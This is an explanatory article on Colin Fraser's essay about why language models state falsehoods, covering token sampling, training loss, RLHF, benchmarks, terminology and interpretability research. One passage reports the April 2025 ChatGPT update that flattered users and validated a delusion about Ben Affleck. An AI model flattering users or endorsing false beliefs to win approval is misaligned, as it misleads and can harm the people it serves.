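# Colin Fraser's essay "Hallucinations, Errors, and Dreams"

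## The essay, its author and how a language model produces text

"Hallucinations, Errors, and Dreams" is an essay by Colin Fraser about the false statements that generative AI systems produce. Fraser asks whether these statements are errors in the same sense as the errors of older software, and how far developers can hope to control them. In 2025 he was a data scientist at Meta, and he also exposed the weaknesses of chatbots in essays on Medium and examples posted on Twitter. His argument depends on a difference between training and use. A model learns from text whose next word already exists, but people then give it prompts for which no next word exists.

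Fraser summarised the essay in an interview with Benjamin Riley, *How to Outwit Generative AI* (2025), published in the newsletter Cognitive Resonance. This account relies on that summary, not the essay itself, so it may miss steps in Fraser's argument. Neither man explains the "dreams" of the title. Riley says the essay came out about a year before they spoke, which would be roughly the spring of 2024. They seem to have spoken in early May 2025, because Fraser mentions a flattering version of ChatGPT that had appeared a couple of weeks earlier, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates that release to 25 April.

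### One token at a time

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Its input and output are made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit.

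Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" as an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. The correct answer is Jon Fosse, but in their example the model outputs Haruki Murakami. Suppose the prompt is "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to" and, for simplicity, only three tokens could come next. The probabilities in the middle column are invented, and the outer columns follow from them.

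| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Haruki | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In the middle column, the software draws "Jon" six times in ten, the network recomputes, and "Fosse" becomes close to certain. One time in four it draws "Haruki", and then "Murakami" is close to certain. The text can continue smoothly from there, because each later token only has to be likely given the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' invented answer goes on to mention Murakami's novels of alienation and surrealism, which is a fair description of his books, although he is the wrong author.

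The third token, "the", doesn't yet determine the name. If "Norwegian" follows it with probability 0.8 and "Japanese" with 0.2, and each adjective determines the name, the chance of ending up with Murakami is 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the same model ran this prompt a hundred times, using the same procedure each time, it would name the wrong laureate about 28 times. The procedure doesn't check the sentence against the Nobel records unless a developer adds a search tool that fetches them.

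Whenever Fraser posts a chatbot's wrong answer, other people reply with screenshots showing a correct answer to the same question. He takes their screenshots as support for his complaint, since a user who gets different answers to the same input doesn't know in advance which is correct.

Developers can change how the software picks a token. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, describes two common settings, temperature and top-p. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and a high one gives less probable tokens more of a chance. In the usual formula, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The outer columns of the table were calculated this way. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least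 p. With p at 0.8, "Jon" and "Haruki" stay and "the" drops out, while with p at 0.5 only "Jon" stays.

So turning down the randomness would help here, but only because the true answer already had the highest probability. If the network had given "Haruki" the 0.60, a temperature near zero would produce Murakami almost every time. These settings control how varied the answers are, but whether the most probable answer is true depends on where the probabilities came from.

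### Base models

A language model's probabilities come from training. A developer takes a huge collection of text, cuts a passage off at some point, and has the network assign probabilities to the next token. The original passage contains the real next token, so the developer can score those probabilities. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the real token. If the passage continued with "Jon" and the network had given "Jon" 0.60, the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it had given "Jon" only 0.25, the penalty would be about 1.39. The training software then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for an enormous number of other passages.

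The penalty measures how closely the model's predictions match the text. If the collection includes a fan's page that wrongly announces Murakami's victory, training on that page raises the probability of "Haruki" just as training on a newspaper report raises the probability of "Jon". The model tends to give true statements higher probability when many texts repeat them and the false versions are scattered, which is much of why these models get so much right.

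A network that has had only this training is a base model (Fraser says "foundation model"). He compares it to the n-gram model, a much older and simpler device that he credits to the mathematician Claude Shannon. The simplest version counts how often each word follows every other word in a body of text, and predicts the next word from those counts. An LLM extends this idea to thousands of preceding words at once, using a function far too complicated to write out as a table of counts.

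Fraser says a base model predicts "basically sort of an average" of all the text that went into it. As his hedging suggests, this description is approximate. The probabilities depend on the prompt, so a prompt that reads like a court judgment gets continuations typical of court judgments. The prediction is therefore closer to an average over texts that resemble the prompt.

One of Fraser's own tests, a variant of the Monty Hall problem, illustrates this. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In Fraser's version the doors are transparent, so the contestant can see the prize and has already picked the right door. He expected a language model to recommend switching anyway, because the internet holds a vast amount of text explaining why one should always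 switch. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, almost always did. When he objected that the doors were transparent, it replied that this was a common misconception. By 2025 newer models rarely failed this version of the puzzle. Fraser was sure that OpenAI had trained on his examples, but he had no direct evidence for that, and a general improvement in the models would produce the same result.

### Training for approval

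Base models make poor products because, Fraser says, their output can be false, offensive or "just weird". A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Companies therefore train the model further. They first train it on examples of the answers they want, often written by people. They then ask people which of two responses they prefer, or whether they liked a response, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people choose. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

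Fraser describes the target of RLHF as the probability that whoever reads the output will give it a thumbs up. The finished chatbot, on his account, strikes a balance between the next word according to all that text and a guess, possibly a wrong one, about what will please the raters. The usual mathematics has the same two parts. Training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

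E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here r(x, y) is the score that a second model, fitted to the raters' choices, gives to an answer y to a prompt x, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. π₀ is the model before this stage. KL is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The higher β is, the closer the model stays to what it learned from text and the less the raters' approval counts.

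Raters often approve of an answer because it is true, so RLHF can make a model more accurate. Fraser grants that the ideal is to show the model more and more correct information until it produces correct information. But a rater who doesn't know who won the Nobel Prize may approve of either name, and people also like answers for reasons other than truth.

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a real example of how favouring responses that please users can lead to bad behaviour. OpenAI reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after release. Fraser told this version that the actor Ben Affleck was sending him messages through his films. It suggested rituals to test this, and eventually agreed that he and Affleck had a spiritual connection.

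He had not read OpenAI's explanation when he spoke to Riley, but guessed that the company had seen the model improve on its tests and had never tried a prompt like his. His guess was about right, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It reports that OpenAI blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the other training signals. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in live comparisons liked it, and the company released it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is still a measure of approval.

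### How "hallucination" came to mean a false statement

Computer scientists were using the word "hallucination" long before chatbots, at first for something desirable. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* (2023) traces it to models of biological neurons in the 1970s, though without citing an example. A clear early case is Mjolsness (1986), *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology. Eric Mjolsness wanted a network that could clean up fingerprint images, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray marks bridge the gaps between them. He planned to build a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage he called "hallucination", and then to modify it so that a real, noisy print would come out as a similar clean one.

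Image researchers took up the word in a similar sense. Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, worked on enlarging pictures of faces, which is useful for surveillance footage, where faces are often tiny. Their program learned from frontal photographs how light and dark typically vary across a face, and used this to fill in detail the camera had not recorded. From as few as two or three images, it produced pictures with 16 to 64 times as many pixels. The extra pixels, they wrote, "are, in effect, hallucinated". In a later paper, *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they called their method a hallucination algorithm and reported that it clearly beat existing ones. The added detail was a well-informed guess and could be wrong about the particular face.

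The unfavourable sense of "hallucination" developed in the 2010s. Andrej Karpathy, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), used the word to describe a small text-generating network making up a web link. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, found researchers applying it to image-captioning and object-detection systems that reported things not in the picture. In machine translation it acquired a fairly exact meaning. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", and by the time of Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) most papers in that field agreed on a similar definition. The output might be good English but have nothing to do with the sentence the system was supposed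 to translate.

Translators tested for hallucinations by comparing the output with the source text, and researchers who worked on automatic summaries did the same. Liu and colleagues point out that an entirely true summary could count as hallucinated under this test if the original document didn't support it. As models grew more capable and people began asking them questions without supplying a document, the test became whether their answers were true. Meta warned in July 2021 that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true".

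ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced the public to this newer sense. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for papers from the decade up to October 2023 and found 333 that defined the term. Almost all of those published before ChatGPT's release came from computer science. Definitions were inconsistent across the 333 papers. Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023.

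People now commonly use "hallucination" to mean a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, though some dispute whether the word fits. The Murakami answer is a clear example. It would not have counted as a hallucination under the older rule from machine translation, because the question included no source text for the answer to depart from.

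## The argument that training has a right answer and use has none

Fraser told Riley his main thesis is that generative AI, in which he includes image generators as well as LLMs, works differently from older machine learning. His example of the older kind is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, in this case photographs with a bird and photographs without one. Developers train it on many photographs of both kinds, and then people give it new ones. It does the same job in use as in training, and every photograph either contains a bird or doesn't.

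LLM training works the same way, because the token that developers cut off a passage is the right answer. When someone types a prompt into a chatbot, nobody has cut off a token, but the network still computes probabilities for the next one as if the prompt came from a longer passage. If a user types "hello", Fraser says, there is no correct next token. He believes this matters for how people can expect models to behave and how far they can control them.

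Riley points out that Fraser's wording is close to that of Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes any query to an LLM as a request of the form "Here's a fragment of text. Tell me how this fragment might go on." Someone who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" wants a fact about the Moon, but the model supplies the words most likely to follow in English text. In this case, "Neil Armstrong" is both. The model uses the same method to continue a sentence about where Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, went after the ring was destroyed.

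Nobody tells the bird classifier the right answer in use either, but someone can check its answer by looking at the photograph. Suppose the developers test the classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs and it gets 950 right. They can report 95% accuracy and expect about the same in use, as long as the new photographs resemble the old ones. If users mostly take pictures at night, accuracy may fall well below that, and the developers can find out by labelling another thousand. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch between training and use, known as distribution shift, among the causes of errors in both classifiers and LLMs. But developers can't check an LLM's next-token predictions in use the same way, because there is no token that originally followed a user's "hello".

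### The loss on a single token

The formula for the training penalty, which developers call the loss, makes Fraser's point exact. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the real next token. Suppose the passage "The capital of France is Paris" is cut off before the last word. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it gave "Paris" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.61, roughly twenty times as large.

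*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives separate formulas for training and use. The training formula needs the true next token at every step, but the formula for use contains no true tokens. So when a model responds to a live prompt, it still assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, but the loss is undefined because nothing determines which probability should go into −ln p.

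A developer could calculate the loss using the token that the software happened to pick. If it picked "Paris" at 0.8, the loss would be 0.22 again, but a model that gave "Lyon" 0.8 and picked it would get the same 0.22. The loss would measure how confident the model was. Or the developer could treat an expert's written answer as the missing ending, which is roughly what companies do when they train a model on example answers. This gives a loss, but it measures how closely the model matches the expert's wording. If the expert wrote just "Paris", and the model nearly always starts with "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.01 as the first word. The loss would then be 4.61, even though the model almost always gets the answer right.

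Fraser is right about the loss, but a finished statement can still be true or false even when there was no correct next token. "The capital of France is Lyon" is false because the capital is Paris, whatever the training loss. Even during training, the right answer in Fraser's sense, which is the token that matches the text, can make a sentence false, as with the fan's page that wrongly announces Murakami's victory.

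The interview blurs this distinction. Riley says that prompts ask for something with "no objective truth to measure against", and Fraser agrees, but his explanation is only about the next word. There may be no true reply to "hello" or a request for a poem, but there is one to a question about the capital of France, and the user wants it.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a different mismatch between training and use, called "exposure bias", which is easy to confuse with Fraser's. In training the model always sees the correct previous tokens, but in use it continues from its own, so one mistake can lead to others. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss this calculation for tasks with a single correct response, where a program might catch a mistake and back up. Fraser's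 point concerns prompts with no single correct response, and it would still hold if the model predicted text perfectly.

### What a model predicts after RLHF

Fraser finds it fairly easy to say what a base model predicts. He thinks the question gets "a lot murkier" after RLHF, because the prediction is then a balance between the training text and the raters' likely approval.

Shanahan sees less of a problem. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public admires and half detests. A base model given "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. If the raters favour neutral answers, the adjusted model might produce "a well-known politician". In his view, the adjusted model is still modelling human language, with a slight skew, but it is now being asked which words are both likely and pleasing to the raters.

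The size of the skew depends on the settings. Under the usual formula for RLHF, the best possible model multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. As before, r is the score fitted to the raters' choices, and β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier probabilities. In the example of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, suppose the earlier model gave Fosse, the true winner, 0.60 and Murakami 0.40. The raters don't know who won and prefer the Murakami answer, so it scores one point more. With β at 5, Murakami's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which fits Shanahan's description. With β at 0.5, it rises to 0.83. That figure is no longer an estimate of how often texts name Murakami, nor is it the chance that he won, so Fraser's "balance" seems the better word.

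Real models show some evidence of this effect. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. They add that models trained further with reinforcement learning may depart from the objective that produces calibration.

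RLHF also weakens Fraser's contrast in one respect, because this part of training resembles use, roughly as the bird classifier's training resembles its use. The model receives prompts with no missing ending and produces its own answers, much as it does in use, and any answer to any prompt has a score r. However, that score still measures approval rather than truth.

### Two plus two, and whether anyone can benchmark hallucinations

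If the loss doesn't measure truth, something else has to, and the usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Riley credits Fraser with the view that it is "basically impossible to benchmark hallucinations", because a query never has one objectively right answer and always has a huge number of possible responses. He also credits Fraser with the example "What is two plus two?" Infinitely many acceptable texts could follow this question, though a person asked it thinks "four". Even "the" is a fine first word if the reply is "the sum of two plus two is four". Fraser answered "For sure" and then asked whether a model that produces "four" has really done the addition.

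A grader can judge a reply once the sentence is complete, even though nobody can mark its first word. "The" could just as well begin "the sum of two plus two is five". There are infinitely many right and wrong replies, but the grader only has to tell whether this one is right.

Kalai and colleagues base their mathematics on this idea. Each prompt has a set of valid responses and a set of erroneous ones, and the model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the erroneous set. Suppose a model answers "Four" with probability 0.50, "The sum of two plus two is four" with 0.30, "It's 4" with 0.19 and "Five" with 0.01. Its error rate is 1%, even though the prompt has more than one correct reply. A tester who can't list every possible reply can estimate the error rate by sampling a thousand replies and counting the false ones, much as the developers counted photographs.

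Their main result turns the language model into something like Fraser's bird classifier. They label a statement "valid" if the model's probability for it is above a threshold, and "error" otherwise, then test these labels on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its mislabeling rate. If it mislabels 5%, as the bird classifier did, roughly 10% or more of what it generates will be wrong. The approximation is good when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated. The proof also assumes that training contains valid replies to the same kinds of prompts that people later use. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where it fails, so the theory can accommodate Fraser's worry about the difference between training and use. But the errors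 they study are ordinary ones, false statements that a checker could mark as false.

Fraser himself marks models' answers right or wrong. He asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, for the starting line-up of every NBA basketball team in its most recent game, and found that it got about nine of the 30 right. He also tested models on sums, and says that even the best ones at the time started to go wrong at around 40 digits. In both cases he had a correct answer to compare with, however the model worded its own.

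Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did the same on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions, each written to have a single answer that won't change over time. A question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, has to specify which city or which company, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both answer "where". A second person answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions where both answers matched. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is graded correct, as is a full sentence giving the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect, and advice to look it up online is graded as not attempted.

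A ChatGPT model grades the answers. The researchers checked 300 of its grades and disagreed with two. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One faulty question asked about the display of John Lennon's Rolls-Royce at an exhibition, but the car had been there in both 2014 and 2015. The grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) accept approximate numbers. In one example, "120k", "119k" and "120,314" all pass, but "113k" fails.

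This is a good answer to the two-plus-two objection, but only for questions like these. Wei and colleagues say they sidestep the open-endedness of language models and don't know whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. A biography might contain fifty claims, some of them vague. For such answers, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a method in which one model lists the factual claims in a response and another looks each one up on the web and marks it true, false or unsure. OpenAI also graded replies to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, so it was measuring truth under conditions close to those of use. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader only 75% of the time, which is a lot of disagreement about what is true, although OpenAI looked into the disagreements and found the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

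*PhantomBench* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks need a verifiable truth to compare answers with, which is often missing for rare and specialised concepts. It asks about concepts that don't exist, so the tester knows that any factual description of them is invented. Fiction raises another difficulty, since "Frodo returned to the Shire" is true in Tolkien's story but not in English history. Liu and colleagues argue that every evaluation should state which world, real or fictional, it judges answers against.

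The choice of questions matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the new model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The test shows whether the new model repeats those errors, but OpenAI warns that the results are not error rates for ordinary use.

"Basically impossible" is therefore too strong, though outsiders have good reason to be wary of the published figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate OpenAI announced for Astra on 3 September was 4.2% in the early afternoon, 2% by that evening and 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run, but a few points is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and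 Mike Hardy, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be about two answers if there were 100 items, which could easily be chance, but 220 answers if there were 10,000.

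## Whether "hallucination" is the wrong word, and how the essay was received

In the published interview, Fraser's account of training and use appears under the heading "Large Language Models are always hallucinating". Fraser doesn't discuss the word there, and the heading is presumably Riley's. The heading expresses the common view that LLMs produce true and false statements by the same procedure (the same-process claim). In the Nobel Prize example, the software draws "Jon" or "Haruki" from a single list of probabilities, and it is working normally when it draws "Haruki".

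Many people who make this claim also object to the word "hallucination". Someone who hallucinates usually sees what is there, and only sometimes, because of illness or a drug, sees what isn't. So the word suggests that an LLM normally reports facts and occasionally malfunctions, but if the LLM follows the same procedure every time, there is no malfunction to repair.

Andrej Karpathy wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and called them "dream machines", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied to his blog. In his view, a prompt starts the dream, the result is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it turns out to be false. The "dreams" in Fraser's title may echo this post, which came out a few months before his essay, but Fraser doesn't mention it in the interview.

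The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, starts from the same premise but treats it as a defect. People say false things for many reasons, such as lying, misremembering or being on drugs. LLMs have no motives, and everything they produce, true or false, comes from statistically reconstructing which words are likely. Marcus concludes that even perfect data would leave some errors, and that the field needs AI built differently, with facts as "first-class citizens". He also says that LLMs "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood". That is a further claim about what happens inside the network, and it doesn't follow from how the software picks tokens.

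### The proposed replacements

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" in their paper *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say without caring whether it is true, unlike liars, who know the truth and hide it. Furze explains in *What are AI hallucinations?* that the three philosophers call an LLM at least a "soft bullshitter", because its designers built it to produce human-looking text and not to track the truth. Bullshit in this sense can be true, so the word covers the Fosse answer as well as the Murakami one.

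Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024) also adopt this term in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*. They asked three OpenAI models for the standard academic references on a technical subject, and most of the papers the models listed didn't exist. They argue that "hallucination" is a judgement people make after the fact, and that no algorithm for truth could separate hallucinated outputs from the rest. But people also judge the bird classifier's answers after the fact, without concluding that its mistakes aren't real.

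The linguist Emily Bender objects to the word "hallucination" on the grounds that hallucinating is a kind of perceiving and only minds perceive. According to Furze, she and her collaborators prefer "undesirable output" and say that the system makes no real distinction between desirable and undesirable text.

Another candidate is "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces to fill a gap, without knowing they are false. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't imply perception. Many readers argued for it in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, though one suspected that a gentler-sounding name would help companies shed a bad reputation. The pseudonymous Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, likewise describes the errors as "connecting the dots between bits of data". He thinks LLMs contain too many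 facts, too systematically arranged, for "bullshit" to fit.

Those readers were responding to Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. According to *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, Alexander argues that models guess because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. The post's own objection is that the word "hallucination" suits companies that want to avoid blame, because people are responsible for their guesses but not always for their hallucinations. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Alexander, says that an earlier draft also compared the models to patients with a brain disorder, but that he dropped the comparison because he couldn't see how training would produce anything similar.

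Another commenter made the good objection that in the main stage of training, the network doesn't output a single guess, and training already heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Alexander's description better fits the later stages, where graders or raters score whole answers.

### Reasons to keep the word

"Hallucination" can name a kind of result without implying anything about its cause. "Wrong forecast" is a useful term, even though a forecaster runs the same computer model on days when the forecast turns out right and on days when it turns out wrong. The word becomes a problem when people infer a cause from it. Furze accepts that the same process produces right and wrong outputs, and he worries that people will expect to cure the problem by fixing the machine's "perceptions". He keeps the word anyway, because people search for it and most of the technical literature uses it.

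Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online claims, thinks overuse has made the term "hallucination" "nearly worthless". Willison quoted this criticism with approval in September 2025. Caulfield says the term once meant things a model made up out of nothing, but people began using it for any error or imperfect summary. In his example, Google's AI search usually handled a common piece of misinformation about a photograph correctly, but sometimes repeated it. He doesn't count the wrong answers as hallucinations, because they accurately summarised web pages that were wrong.

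Willison had run into this problem in December 2024, when Google's search summary announced a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. The details came from a website where fans post their own ideas for sequels. Willison called it a hallucination, and readers objected that the LLM had done its job of summarising the pages it received. He agreed it wasn't a classic LLM hallucination, but said Google's system as a whole was still making false statements about the world.

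Karpathy would broaden "hallucination" to cover every output, but then saying that a model hallucinated would convey nothing. Caulfield would narrow the word, which makes it more informative, but applying it requires finding out where a claim came from. That is easy when a search tool lists the pages it used. When an LLM answers without searching, users can't tell whether "Murakami" came from a fan's page in the training text or from no particular source.

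In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) keep the word "hallucination" but restrict it to wrong answers that give no sign of doubt. They examined 91 papers with the word in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. They also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

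Kim and colleagues then use a test to divide hallucinations into two kinds. Suppose a model answers "Haruki Murakami" to the Nobel question. The tester rewords the question in about ten ways, without adding hints. If any version gets "Jon Fosse", the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an admission of doubt, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

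They re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. So the distinction has practical value, although the test can count a lucky guess as a stored fact. For example, if a model with no relevant information had an independent 20% chance of guessing right on each attempt, it would get at least one of ten attempts right about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

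### Recalling and guessing inside the network

The same-process claim is true of the cycle in which the network computes probabilities and the software picks a token. But the network does a great deal of calculation before it produces the probabilities, and that calculation varies with the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "basketball" a probability of 0.97 when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but gives five sports about 0.2 each when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The software draws from both lists in the same way. For Jordan, however, the network may have retrieved a fact connected with the name, while for Batkin it may only have worked out that the answer should be a sport.

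Fraser himself distinguishes a model's output from its internal computation when he asks whether a model that answers "four" has really added two and two. He thinks a wrong answer to a 40-digit sum proves that the model wasn't adding. That goes too far, since a child who forgets to carry a one has still been adding. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it is doing.

At each layer, the network represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in this list, called features or directions, that appear with some inputs and not others. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes.

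In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some patterns appeared almost exclusively with known names and others almost exclusively with unknown ones. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" triggered the known pattern, and "20 Angry Men" the unknown one.

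These patterns also affected the answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown pattern made the smaller chat model refuse almost every time, while removing it made refusals much rarer. Ferrando and colleagues traced this partly to the components that normally carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These components gave less weight to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown pattern made them give less weight to known names too. In this respect, retrieving a fact and filling a gap are different computations, though the same software picks the token afterwards.

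In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When they had the model simply continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

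They also examined an error that the model made without any interference. It named a famous paper on image recognition when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who didn't write it, but declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers. Karpathy's name weakly activated the familiar-name features, which probably prevented a refusal even though the model had no particular paper to retrieve. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused.

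This is good evidence against the strongest version of the same-process claim, but it has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they describe are successes. They had to make large changes to the features to get interesting effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

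Familiarity with a name is also different from having the right answer, so Ferrando and colleagues set the refusals aside and looked for a pattern that appeared before wrong answers but not before right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the best pattern would distinguish them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models (2025)* also reports internal signals that separate upcoming correct answers from incorrect ones. Bender's view that the system makes no real distinction is therefore too strong, though a signal that is wrong about a quarter of the time is a poor guide to truth.

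The internal signals may not help at all with some false statements. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors that rest on misleading associations. They find that when a model relies on such an association, its internal state largely overlaps with its state when it recalls a fact, and standard detectors fail. The Murakami error could be of this kind, since people have speculated for years about him winning the prize. Marcus has a point here, because the networks' knowledge-related signals mainly track whether the model is recalling something, and what it recalls may be false.

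In other cases, the right answer is present inside the model, but the model doesn't output it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested models from three families on factual questions. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could read the correct first token from the middle layers, but a different token ranked first at the end. The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If "Haruki" has a score of 14.5 and "Jon" has 14.0, "Haruki" is e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times as likely. Adding one point to the score for "Jon" would make "Jon" about 1.65 times as likely as "Haruki".

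Ruscio and Thompson took cases where models had answered wrongly and raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, the right token then ranked first in the majority of these cases, but most of the full answers were still wrong. In errors like these, the true and false answers compete within a single computation, and a small difference in score decides between them. This is close to what the same-process claim describes.

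A model can have an internal signal that perfectly separates real things from invented ones and still make up answers about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a simple statistical test could separate the two groups perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about a set of 100 invented items. Strengthening one version of the detection signal cut this to about 40%, but strengthening another made the model invent answers more often.

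The angle they measured between a direction that detects invented names and one that produces refusals was about 83 degrees. That is close to a right angle, so pushing the model along one direction barely moves it along the other. A direction between the two worked better. On new questions, it produced refusals for 73% of the obviously invented names and 60% of the plausible ones, while wrongly refusing only 1.8% of the real questions. Galeone and colleagues found similar angles in four models, all small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The angles may differ in the largest commercial models.

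"Guess," one of the proposed words, fits the pickleball answer well because the model had little information besides the category. It fits less well when the model has learned a misleading association, or when the right answer is only slightly less probable than a wrong one. "Hallucination" in its common sense covers all three cases because it describes only the result.

### Responses to the essay

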